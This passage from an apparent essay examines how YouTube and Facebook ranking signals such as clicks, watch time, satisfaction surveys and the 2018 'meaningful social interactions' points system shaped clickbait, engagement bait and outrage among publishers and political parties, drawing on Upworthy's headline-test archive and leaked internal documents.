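### The case for an arresting title

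The guide also gives a reason to keep titles honest. According to a passage that Limboy quotes, the title and thumbnail set viewers' expectations, and viewers are likely to leave if the video doesn't meet them. Many creators conclude that a striking title is fine as long as the video delivers what the title promises. On this reasoning, some makers of educational videos openly use clickbait, meaning titles or thumbnails that attract clicks by exaggerating or withholding what the video contains.

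People who defend vivid titles have a point. A good chemistry video might get clicks from 3% of people with a plain title and 6% with a vivid one. If viewers watch for just as long on average, the vivid title has led twice as many people to something worthwhile, and few of them can feel cheated. Popular science books also have livelier covers than university textbooks, and people don't consider them bad books because of it.

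The argument is weaker when every producer acts on it, since nobody moves up the ranking if all the titles become twice as enticing. A creator who prefers a plain, accurate title then loses views to people whose videos are no better. Viewers also learn less from titles, because a promise of something amazing does little to help them choose a video when every title includes one.

### Testing thumbnails by watch time

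Heart had to compare thumbnails across different videos. Creators can now run an A/B test, which shows different versions to different viewers at the same time, as news publishers have long done with headlines. YouTube introduced its own tool to a limited group in 2023 and expanded it over the next two years, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *YouTube “Test & Compare” Thumbnails*. A creator uploads up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of the two. YouTube tests them for up to two weeks and then shows everyone the version with the highest watch time, according to its help page *A/B test titles & thumbnails*.

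Creators most commonly test for click-through rate, according to Descript (2024), a company that makes video-editing software. The choice of measure can change the winner. In this invented example, each thumbnail for the same video gets 1,000 showings:

| Thumbnail | Clicks | Average viewing time | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50 | 3 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Exaggerated | 80 | 2.5 minutes | 200 minutes |
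| False | 90 | 1 minute | 90 minutes |

The false thumbnail would win a test by clicks and come last in YouTube's tool. A creator who tests everything by clicks can therefore end up deceiving viewers without intending to. But the tool still ranks the exaggerated thumbnail above the accurate one. If the 50 people who would have clicked anyway still watch for three minutes each, the other 30 watch for only 50 minutes in total, an average of 1 minute 40 seconds each. They may leave annoyed, but their time still counts in the thumbnail's favour.

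### Satisfaction surveys

YouTube had recognised this flaw in watch time before it built the tool. In YouTube's 2021 explanation of its recommendation system, Goodrow admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The company therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never get or answer a survey, so a model predicts how they would have responded. YouTube holds back some of the real answers to check the predictions.

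In the example above, suppose the 50 willing viewers give five stars and the 30 disappointed ones give two. The exaggerated thumbnail then earns 150 minutes of valued watch time, no more than the accurate one. A rating is also harder to fake than a click, since the producer doesn't choose who gets a survey. But a model predicts most of the ratings in the system, and a producer may still gain from whatever raises its predictions.

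In July 2026 the testing tool still chose a winner by each version's share of watch time, not by these ratings, according to Rentz and Sweatt in *YouTube Thumbnail Tester*. A creator who follows the tool's results may therefore pick thumbnails that do worse on the measure YouTube says it cares about.

Goodrow also gave some evidence that sensational videos can reduce a platform's watch time. After YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style content, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such content. A system that maximised only each person's next few minutes of viewing would not have produced this small gain.

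### The rule on egregious clickbait

On 18 December 2024, YouTube (2024) announced stricter enforcement against "egregious clickbait", starting in India. It defined the term as a title or thumbnail that promises or claims something the video doesn't deliver, especially about breaking news or current events. YouTube would remove offending videos but not immediately issue strikes, the formal warnings that can lead to a channel's removal, according to Firstpost's *YouTube to crack down on videos by Indian users that feature clickbait* (2024). In a January 2025 policy update, YouTube said more countries would follow over the next few months.

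Misleading titles had been against the rules since at least 2008, so the change was mainly in enforcement. It was also narrow, because a title that exaggerates a little, or a video that makes people wait nine minutes for the knockout, does not break a promise outright. YouTube's 2025 and 2026 rules on mass-produced and reposted video deal with a different problem.

YouTube still recommends some videos with plainly misleading thumbnails. Android Authority reported that many users had complained about a 16-second video that kept appearing in their recommendations. Its thumbnail was an AI-generated image of topless women, who did not appear in the video, and the channel had used similar thumbnails before. The reply girls had used the same trick with pictures of themselves. Watch time can't easily explain why YouTube recommended the video so widely, because each full viewing adds only 16 seconds.

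## Headline testing, clickbait and engagement bait on Facebook, 2012 to 2017

Facebook still rewarded clicks when YouTube moved away from them in March 2012. If many people clicked on a link, Facebook's algorithm showed the post higher in the feed and to more people. At the end of that month, the political activist Eli Pariser and Peter Koechley co-founded Upworthy. The website took existing videos on subjects such as bullying and poverty, gave them new headlines and counted on people to share them.

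Koechley, one of Upworthy's founders, told Nieman Lab in 2012 that staff chose videos by asking whether the world would be a better place if a million people saw them. The videos could do good only if people clicked on them, and many other publishers soon adopted Upworthy's way of getting clicks.

### The curiosity gap

A typical Upworthy headline hinted at something moving or shocking but left out what it was. Upworthy's staff called the missing information a "curiosity gap". One headline began "His first 4 sentences are interesting. The 5th blew my mind." Pariser later admitted that this headline was bad and misleading, according to NPR's *Upworthy Was One of the Hottest Sites Ever* (2017).

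The idea matches an older theory in psychology. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in what they know. The feeling is intense and short-lived, goes with impulsive behaviour, and tends to disappoint when satisfied. A click on such a headline is a poor sign of value, because people can badly want an answer they won't much enjoy, and may not have wanted it before they saw the headline. Andras Molnar, who studies decision-making and was quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, says clickbait "creates a feeling of deprivation out of thin air".

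These headlines had another advantage on Facebook because they often came with a friend's recommendation. Columbia Journalism Review noted that people had to click to find out what their friend was talking about. It called the resulting clicks a false message to Facebook and predicted that Facebook would not allow the practice indefinitely.

### How Upworthy chose a headline

Upworthy told its writers to produce at least 25 headlines for every item. One item in 2012 was a video of Congressman Luis Gutiérrez attacking an Arizona immigration law using photographs of celebrities. In one draft headline, the writers named the law and said that Gutiérrez would explain what was wrong with it, but Upworthy published "What Are Selena Gomez And Justin Bieber Doing In The House Of Representatives?"

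The site then ran A/B tests, usually of four or five versions. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Editors combined headlines and images into "packages", and the website showed each visitor one at random and counted how many people clicked. The editors watched the running totals and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They usually published the winner but sometimes chose another version, and if they disliked all the results, they wrote new packages and tested again.

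Because Upworthy tested its headlines, its staff didn't have to understand why one worked. MediaShift (2012) reported that an Upworthy staff member told a conference that year that people's intuitions would be wrong 90% of the time, and that interns had written the site's two biggest headline hits. Content farms such as Demand Media had used data to decide which articles to commission, while Upworthy used it to decide how to present videos that others had already paid to make, which cost even less.

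In October 2012, with about a dozen staff, the site expected 7 million visitors. Thirteen months later it had 87 million.

### What the tests show

The archive that Matias and colleagues published contains 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015. In these tests, the website showed 150,817 packages about 538 million times and received 8.2 million clicks. Companies rarely release such data, so the archive is an unusually good record of what a producer learned about its audience.

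In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used it to test whether negative words attract more clicks. They registered their hypotheses before they received the main data, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards. Of the 22,743 tests they received, 12,448 compared at least two different headlines. Those tests included 53,699 headlines, which were shown 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times. A program classified words such as "wrong" and "awful" as negative and words such as "love" and "beautiful" as positive.

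In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word added about three clicks to the average of 139 per 10,000 showings. Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) estimates that going from no negative words to five would raise a typical rate from 1.13% to 1.22%.

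Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, those associated with fear or joy lowered it, and anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected anger and fear to attract clicks. They suggest that these emotions may matter more when people decide what to share, since others can see what a person shares but not what they click.

Upworthy replied to the study that a negative word does not make a headline negative, and gave the example "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong". This is a fair objection to the claim that people prefer bad news, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that headlines with negative words got more clicks.

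Changing the whole headline could have a far larger effect than adding one word. In one test, 0.21% of viewers clicked a headline that asked supporters of American troops to give up 12 minutes, while 0.92% clicked one about a woman whose boss tried to silence her after she was raped at work. Both headlines led to the same story, so its click rate more than quadrupled with no change to its content. In the invented example of four articles, clicks no longer reflected an article's worth once the headlines changed. Upworthy's tests confirm that headlines alone can change clicks by that much, but they don't show whether the worst stories gained the most.

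Luck also helped decide which packages won Upworthy's tests. The average package was shown about 3,600 times and got 54 clicks. With so few clicks, chance alone typically moves the count by about seven in either direction. If editors tested five equally good packages, the luckiest would therefore appear about 16% better than the average, several times the effect of a negative word. Editors who stopped a test when they liked the totals would have made this worse. Robertson and colleagues could detect the effect of single words only by combining thousands of tests.

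### Did vagueness win?

It is less certain that the curiosity gap itself caused Upworthy's success. The headline about the woman and her boss beat a vaguer one. But in another test, about a child asked to choose between cartoon figures, the winning headline revealed almost nothing except that the child's choice had "crushed" the writer.

More systematic comparisons also disagree. *The curiosity effect*, which combines a lab experiment with a field test, found in the lab that people expected clearer information from headlines that summarised the story, which made them expect to engage more with the news than after some of the curiosity headlines. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, report that earlier lab and field experiments conflict on which style works better, and propose that the answer depends on how concrete a headline is. This makes sense if curiosity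 requires a specific question, since a headline would then need enough detail to raise the question without answering it.

### What the tests cannot show

Upworthy recorded only whether a visitor clicked, so the archive can't show whether people liked what they found or felt cheated. Robertson and colleagues state that they make no claim about readers' experience. The participants were already visiting Upworthy's site, so they may have liked its style more than the average Facebook user did.

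No test lasted long enough to measure how a headline affected later ones. In the archive, headlines from later in the period got fewer clicks. Robertson and colleagues' model implies that the odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation in time, while an increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of negative words raised the odds by only 1.5%. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best while it was new. But Upworthy did not assign dates at random, and its audience and page layout also changed over those two years, so readers tiring of the style is only one possible explanation.

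There are also no fully reliable tests from the months when Upworthy was most popular. Between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, a fault probably caused the website to serve one package at a time instead of mixing them randomly. In a later correction, Matias and colleagues reported that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. The Upworthy Research Archive reports that the fault did not materially change the findings of six earlier studies.

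### The fall in Upworthy's traffic

Upworthy's monthly visitors fell from 87 million to 68 million in December 2013, 49 million in January 2014 and about 20 million by November 2014, according to company figures reported by NPR. More than half of that fall had happened by January, before Facebook announced its first rule specifically against clickbait headlines in August 2014. The Next Web's *Facebook’s crackdown on “engagement bait” is long overdue* (2017) nevertheless attributes the early losses to a crackdown on clickbait.

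A more likely cause is a change that Facebook announced in December 2013, which favoured "high quality" articles over memes. Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works* noted that several similar sites had also peaked in November. Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* cited estimates from the measurement firm comScore that traffic fell by 51% at Upworthy, 47% at Elite Daily and 22% at Vice between November and January. A comScore executive doubted that seasonal changes could explain drops of 30%.

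Stein recalls in *No, Facebook does not just “show people what they want”* that the change halved Upworthy's traffic overnight on 19 December. The company's figures roughly fit this. Eighteen days at November's level and thirteen at half of it would give about 69 million visitors for December, and a whole month at half would give 44 million for January. This is only a rough check, because a monthly total counts each person once, no matter how many days they visit.

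The fall may also have a less dramatic explanation. An analysis in HuffPost argued that November was the exception, because two Upworthy posts happened to spread enormously that month. Koechley also called November a spike. Any comparison that starts with a site's best month will tend to show a fall. Digiday added that BuzzFeed, which also relied on Facebook, grew from 22.6 million to 26 million visitors over the same two months. Facebook's share of the traffic to sites such as Upworthy also stayed about the same, but it would probably have shrunk if they had lost visitors only from Facebook.

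The spike can explain why the fall began but not why it continued, because by April 2014 comScore's count was at its lowest since the previous August, before the spike. At the time, Pariser attributed the decline to Upworthy's own choices, according to Benton Institute's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014). The site had decided to publish fewer stories that were merely uplifting. Three years later, he told NPR that a big part of the reason was Facebook's wish to promote its own content. Facebook's change probably contributed, since several similar sites shrank at the same time, but the public figures aren't enough to separate its effect from those of a lucky month ending, Upworthy's choices and readers' boredom.

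Upworthy's response is better documented than its decline. *Upworthy pivoted, and you'll never guess what happened next* (Ingram, 2015) recounts how rivals had quickly copied its style. In March 2015 Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and promised to change. The company hired a chief story officer and published more directly on Facebook. By 2017 its website still had about 20 million visitors a month, but it said its videos and articles reached 200 million people a month through the feed. It has since stopped testing headlines.

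### From likes to reading time, 2014

In April 2014, Facebook reduced the reach of posts that asked for likes, according to The Next Web's *Facebook cleans up News Feed by reducing click-bait headlines* (2014). In August it banned "like-gating", in which a business required people to like its page before they could get a discount or play a game. The ban applied at once to new apps and from 5 November to existing ones. Facebook didn't need a ranking signal for this, because it could forbid the practice in its terms for developers. Many developers reportedly gave up like-gating, but there seem to be no figures on how many, or on what they did instead.

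Clickbait was a harder problem because Facebook's data conflicted. The New York Times reported in 2017 that people kept telling the company in surveys that they hated teasing headlines, but still clicked on them. Facebook wanted a signal in its data that people disliked Upworthy posts, whereas an editor could have just shown fewer of them. From 2013, it collected that signal by paying a panel of more than a thousand people to answer questions about their feeds.

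El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, announced the result on 25 August. In an initial survey, people had preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article 80% of the time. Facebook would now use two signals to find the other kind:

- *Time away from Facebook.* If people clicked on a link and came straight back, they had probably not found what they wanted.
- *Clicks compared with reactions.* If many people clicked but few liked, shared or commented on the story, it had probably disappointed them.

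The first signal resembles YouTube's switch to watch time and gave publishers a similar reason to delay what the headline promised. Digiday objected that the signal could penalise publishers who delivered the news efficiently. A reader who wants a football score may be satisfied after five seconds.

Both signals also measured disappointment with the content behind the link, although the survey question was about headlines. An Upworthy headline might reveal nothing but lead to an excellent four-minute video. People would stay to watch it and might well share it, so neither signal would identify the post as clickbait. The second signal also gave publishers a new reason to ask for likes and comments, which would make a heavily clicked post look more worthwhile. There's no good evidence on how many publishers did this deliberately.

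In Facebook's own account two years later, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) wrote, only in general terms, that the change had helped but that Facebook was "still seeing Pages rely on clickbait headlines". In the meantime, the company had added more measures of time. According to Fortune (2016), it began counting in 2015 how long people read articles within the feed, even if they did not react to them, and in early 2016 how long they spent with particular stories.

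### Reading the headline itself, 2016 and 2017

In August 2016 Facebook began to examine the wording of headlines. Its staff classified tens of thousands of them by whether each left out information readers needed to understand the article, and whether it exaggerated. "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" leaves out who fell. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates if the article's only point is that it is possible to eat too many.

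A program then looked for phrases that were common in clickbait and rare elsewhere. Peysakhovich and Hendrix compare it to an email spam filter. Facebook did not publish its formula, but an invented example shows how such a filter can work. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 headlines are clickbait. The phrase "what happens next" appears in 5% of the clickbait and 0.05% of the rest, which makes 500 clickbait headlines and 45 others. The probability that a headline with this phrase is clickbait is then:

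$$\frac{500}{500+45}\approx 92\%$$

Unlike reading time, this method can catch a teasing headline on a good article, and it works before anyone has clicked. In principle, it is also easy to evade. A writer can keep the same curiosity gap by replacing "what happens next" with a phrase the program hasn't learned, at least until Facebook's staff label more examples. On Science Friday's *People Don’t Like Clickbait. You’ll Never Believe Facebook’s Reaction*, the journalist Will Oremus predicted that publishers would respond to the new rules by finding other ways to game the feed. Facebook released no data showing how often they reworded headlines to escape the filter.

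Facebook demoted all links from pages and websites that consistently used clickbait, and lifted the demotion if they stopped. Like Google's Panda update, this put a producer's whole output at risk. But publishers who used clickbait only now and then could avoid demotion. The marketing executive Wesley Farris told Digiday that demoting whole pages might miss "the reputable publication that publishes the occasional nefarious headline".

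The next update, in May 2017, dealt with this by demoting individual posts as well. Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017), in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*, also announced that Facebook would look for withholding and exaggeration separately, which it had found more effective after the previous year's update. A headline that withholds information may end in "And Saw THIS…", while one that exaggerates may call ginger tea "the secret to everlasting youth". The second states its whole claim, so a program that looks for missing information can miss it. Staff now labelled hundreds of thousands of headlines, about ten times as many as before, and Facebook began testing the system in more languages. By the end of 2018 it had added at least ten, including Hindi, Russian and Indonesian.

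In August 2017, three months after its headline update, Facebook took action against video clickbait, including pictures with fake play buttons that linked to another website (Huddleston, 2017, *Facebook Declares War on Video Clickbait*). Some publishers may have moved from teasing words to misleading images, which a headline filter can't detect. But Facebook did not say whether the practice had grown since May, and publishers may simply have been using both.

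Clickbait producers moved faster than Facebook. Upworthy peaked 20 months after its launch, and by late 2013 clickbait had overrun the feed, according to The New York Times. Facebook announced its first clickbait rule nine months later and didn't judge the headlines of individual posts until 2017. It could change the ranking of every post almost at once, but it first had to decide that people didn't want what they were clicking on, and then find a way to recognise it. None of its three announcements about headlines included figures for how much clickbait people saw before or after the changes, so they can't be used to measure how well each round worked.

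### Engagement bait

Clickbait exploits people's curiosity to get clicks, while engagement bait asks for the actions that a ranking formula counts. On 18 December 2017 Facebook announced that it would demote engagement bait, and named five kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | What the post asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vote baiting | A reaction, comment or share that serves as a vote | "Heart for cats, thumbs up for dogs!" |
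| React baiting | A like or another reaction | "Like this if you love summer!" |
| Share baiting | A share | "Share with ten friends to win a holiday!" |
| Tag baiting | The name of a friend in the comments | "Tag a friend who is always late!" |
| Comment baiting | A particular word, number or symbol in the comments | "Comment YES if you love your mum!" |

These posts take little effort to make, and responding takes a second. Suppose 10,000 people see a photo of a cat and a dog, and 200 of them like it. If the post also asks them to vote, perhaps 600 will react. The photo is no better, but the ranking system now has three times as many reactions to learn from and will predict more reactions to the next such post. Tagging a friend also helps the producer, because the friend gets a notification and may come to look.

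Political groups also used engagement bait. The Next Web's article on the 2017 rule gives the example of Britain First, a small far-right party that often wrote "SHARE IF YOU AGREE" on its posts. Its page passed a million followers and became the most followed in British politics. The article attributes this to the party's use of Facebook, but the requests to share came with inflammatory political content, and the follower count doesn't show how much each contributed.

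Facebook's staff reviewed and categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to develop a machine learning model that detects engagement bait, according to Silverman and Huang in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*. Facebook would demote individual posts that used the tactic, and would demote pages that used it repeatedly more strictly. As with Panda, this meant that a page risked more than the reach of the offending posts. Facebook phased in the page-level penalty over several weeks to give publishers time to adapt.

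Facebook exempted requests for help, advice or recommendations, such as a report of a missing child, a fundraising appeal or a question about where to travel. Without this exemption, the rule would have penalized some of the most useful posts on the site. But the exemption makes the model's task harder, since "please share" can appear in both a search for a missing child and a fake prize draw. A page that used to ask people to vote for a haircut could also get round the rule by presenting the same picture as a request for advice.

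It is hard to say how many producers tried this, and the best evidence of their response is Facebook's later additions to the rule. During 2018 the company extended it from English to about 20 other languages. It began to demote comments containing engagement bait in November 2018, and videos with bait in the spoken audio in January 2019. Silverman and Huang don't explain why Facebook added comments and audio. Producers may have moved their requests there to avoid the model, or Facebook may have been covering places the rule had missed from the start.

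All of Facebook's examples of engagement bait were explicit requests, which a model can learn to recognise from their wording. A post that made people angry enough to comment without being asked was much harder to define as bait. In January 2018, Facebook announced a new ranking formula that gave comments more weight.

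## Facebook's 2018 formula and the turn to outrage

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the new formula on 11 January 2018. It favoured posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, such as friends talking in the comments. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with family and friends. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and presented this as a sacrifice.

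The company also had a less public motive, which emerged in 2021 after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that people had for years been posting less about their own lives. Facebook's teams never really worked out why, but they feared users might eventually leave. The company hoped the new formula would bring the comments back.

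### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook measured MSI with a points system. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the values for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (such as "love" or "angry"), or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz instead give 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP, but their other figures match. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

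Staff chose these values in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments to predict how much more people would post after receiving them. The 30 points for a comment therefore partly reflect how well comments encourage people to keep posting. That makes sense for someone sharing photos with friends, but a newspaper will keep posting whatever comments it gets. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

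An invented example shows what the points rewarded. A town councillor posts a photo of the reopened library, which gets 1,000 likes and no comments. She then posts an insulting remark about cyclists, which gets 100 likes and 40 hostile comments of at least five words each:

$$\text{Library: } 1{,}000\times 1 = 1{,}000$$

$$\text{Cyclists: } 100\times 1 + 40\times 30 = 1{,}300$$

The insult scores higher with about a seventh as many responses. Facebook ranked posts by predicting how each viewer would respond rather than by totals like these, but a post that already has 40 comments will usually seem likely to get another.

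The numbers for closeness can reverse this result. If the likes come from the councillor's friends and the comments from strangers, each comment is worth only 9 points and the insult scores 460. More than 100 hostile strangers would have to comment for the insult to outscore the library post. Angry posts can attract that many, particularly when people reshare them.

The morning after the announcement, Facebook's head of news partnerships, Campbell Brown, emailed a couple of dozen publishers. According to the text in Digiday's *‘This change will take some time to figure out’*, she warned that some pages would lose reach and explained that comments, shares and messages would count for more than likes and reactions. Publishers therefore knew from the first week that they needed to get people talking, although they did not know the weight given to each kind of interaction.

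### What publishers reported

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive content was going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If every comment was long enough to count as significant and every share was a plain one, the post earned 545,000 points before any adjustment for closeness.

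BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He added that junk science, extremely disturbing news and gross images were also doing well.

Peretti had a commercial reason to complain about the formula. BuzzFeed's traffic was 13% lower in the first half of 2018 than in the previous six months, according to comScore figures that Hagey and Horwitz cite. ABC News lost 12%, Breitbart 46% and the local forum site Topix 53%. But Peretti was also admitting that his own company felt pushed to make worse content, which is unflattering to BuzzFeed.

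Facebook's researchers found some support for the complaint. In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative. After looking at 13 other popular publishers and domains, the researcher concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. But upsetting news can attract both clicks and negative comments, so the comments may not have caused the clicks. The researcher also predicted that some publishers would exploit the incentive at their audience's expense. Other company researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were already shifting their posts towards outrage, though Hagey and Horwitz give no figures for publishers.

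### What political parties reported

The most specific testimony comes from an April 2019 internal report that two Facebook researchers wrote after a trip to the European Union. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new formula. Parties also told the researchers that engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had fallen dramatically.

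In Spain, parties had learned that harsh attacks on their opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". According to Metz, they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. A party that stops attacking loses reach to rivals that carry on, so each may continue even if all would prefer a milder campaign. Parties employ people to watch engagement figures, but ordinary users may also learn from likes and replies to express more outrage, a possibility that later experiments tested.

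According to Polskie Radio, a Facebook employee reported that extremist parties in several countries celebrated how the 2018 formula rewarded their "provocation strategies" on subjects such as immigration.

Outside data support only part of the Polish account. Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender examined the official pages of Poland's major parties for a *Washington Post* report, reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before then. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned negative when it lost the 2015 elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018.

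Neither party's record fits a shift to 80% negative posts because of the formula. Facebook didn't name the party in its report, so it may have been a smaller one. Or the change may have happened on unofficial pages, where Batorski said much of the parties' fighting took place. So the Polish data are better evidence that Facebook users rewarded attacks than that the big parties responded by making more of them.

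Staff at two smaller parties described the same reward. Anna Sikora, who ran social media for the left-wing party Razem, said that a post quoting an opponent's stupid remark reached lots of people, while posts without "blood" reached only the party's supporters. The far-right Confederation party had 664,000 followers, the largest presence of any Polish party, but only 11 seats in parliament. Its head of social media attributed "70%" of its election success to Facebook. But Confederation formed in late 2018 and never campaigned under the old formula, so its results before and after the change can't be compared.

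The Spanish evidence has a similar gap. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that the proportion of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began before Facebook introduced the formula, and it followed clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, which themselves gave people reasons to be hostile.

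### Downstream MSI

The European parties blamed the weight on reshares in particular. Facebook's data scientists came to a similar view and traced part of the problem to a prediction called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A user could therefore see a post largely because strangers were likely to argue about it later.

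Facebook has not published the exact calculation, but an invented example illustrates the idea. Suppose a viewer could see either a friend's recipe or an accusation against a politician. The viewer is more likely to comment on the recipe but might reshare the accusation, and each reshare would draw roughly three comments from other people.

| Expected points | Recipe | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer's own comment | 5% × 30 = 1.5 | 2% × 30 = 0.6 |
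| Viewer's plain reshare | 0 | 3% × 5 = 0.15 |
| Comments after a reshare | 0 | 3% × 3 × 30 = 2.7 |
| Total | 1.5 | 3.45 |

Without the downstream comments, the accusation would score only 0.75 and the recipe would come first.

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. He wrote that political operatives and publishers had told the company that the formula had led them to rely more on negativity and sensationalism. Early tests then showed that weakening downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

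Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, wanted to extend the change to other subjects. In a memo that April, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but had added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition is hard to satisfy. If hostile comments count towards MSI, a change that reduces them will tend to reduce MSI too, even when users are better off. Facebook would then reject the fix because it lowers the faulty measure. Zuckerberg had some reason for caution, since tests had suggested that the formula kept more people using Facebook each day. But he could have judged the change by its effect on those users.

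Restricting the change to civic and health posts also left gaps. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* notes that the program for recognising civic content missed much of it in many countries at risk of violence. Staff planned a one-month controlled test of removing the downstream prediction for every post in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. The test would also compare two other measures: slowing fast-spreading posts and demoting reshares of reshares.

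Producers can't evade such rules by changing the wording, as they can with Facebook's clickbait filter. But the rules would also hold back harmless posts that people pass on, such as an appeal to find a lost dog. The staff intended them for crises, when that drawback matters less.

### The angry reaction

The weights on emoji reactions were easier to change than the downstream prediction, but changing them also took years. Facebook began to count each reaction as five likes in 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). It lowered the figure to four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

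By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, low-quality political news and anti-vaccine posts. Staff proposed cutting the weight of angry reactions that year, but Facebook abandoned the worldwide plan at the last minute because it was wary of treating some emotions differently from others. Zuckerberg had told a user that people could click "angry" to show they disliked something, although Facebook would then show them more of it.

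Reason (2021) objected that news coverage exaggerated the importance of anger. "Love" had the same weight as "angry", and users clicked it 11 billion times a week, about 25 times as often, so the formula did not reward anger alone. But these Facebook-wide figures include many personal posts, such as those about babies and weddings, and don't show which reactions a party can expect when it writes about its opponents. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* examined posts by news media and politicians and found that "angry" was the most popular reaction, and that posts about the opposing political side were especially likely to attract it.

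After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active. This suggests that the weight was harmful and that the company lost little by removing it. The finding doesn't show whether producers changed what they posted, since reordering existing posts could have had the same effect. Hostile comments still counted toward a post's ranking. Confederation said in October 2021 that it hadn't noticed much difference.

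At about the same time, Facebook stopped counting comments of a single character. Until then, a comment of just "yes" or a full stop had been worth 15 likes. Since December 2017, the company had been demoting posts that asked for such comments, so for nearly three years its system penalized these posts while also giving them credit for the comments they attracted.

A high enough score could also make a penalty ineffective. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some reached as much as a billion. Facebook could demote a bad post by halving its score, but this made no practical difference to a post that still had half a billion points.

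### Facebook's defence

Facebook replied to the reporting in October 2021 in a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. The company argued that political divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed, and that they had narrowed in some other countries where people use social media heavily. It also pointed out that misinformation and polarising content circulate in messaging apps that don't rank content.

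These are reasonable points against the view that Facebook is the main cause of political division. They do not refute the narrower complaint, because a formula can lead a party to post more attacks even in a country that was already divided.

Facebook also had evidence that the formula had benefits. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using the site each day. Content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. In a November 2019 research note, staff judged that the formula had been good for most of the company's measures during 2018, including revenue. But it had reduced daily use on Android phones in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it no longer increased the number of visits.

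Most of these benefits are engagement figures, so they can't show whether people valued what the formula gave them. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users thought the quality of their feeds had declined.

### Later comparisons

The internal testimony has no control group. The parties and publishers who spoke to Facebook were not a representative sample of producers, and some had reasons to blame an algorithm for their own choices. A better test would compare their posts with similar content that the formula did not rank, or at least count what a broad group of producers posted.

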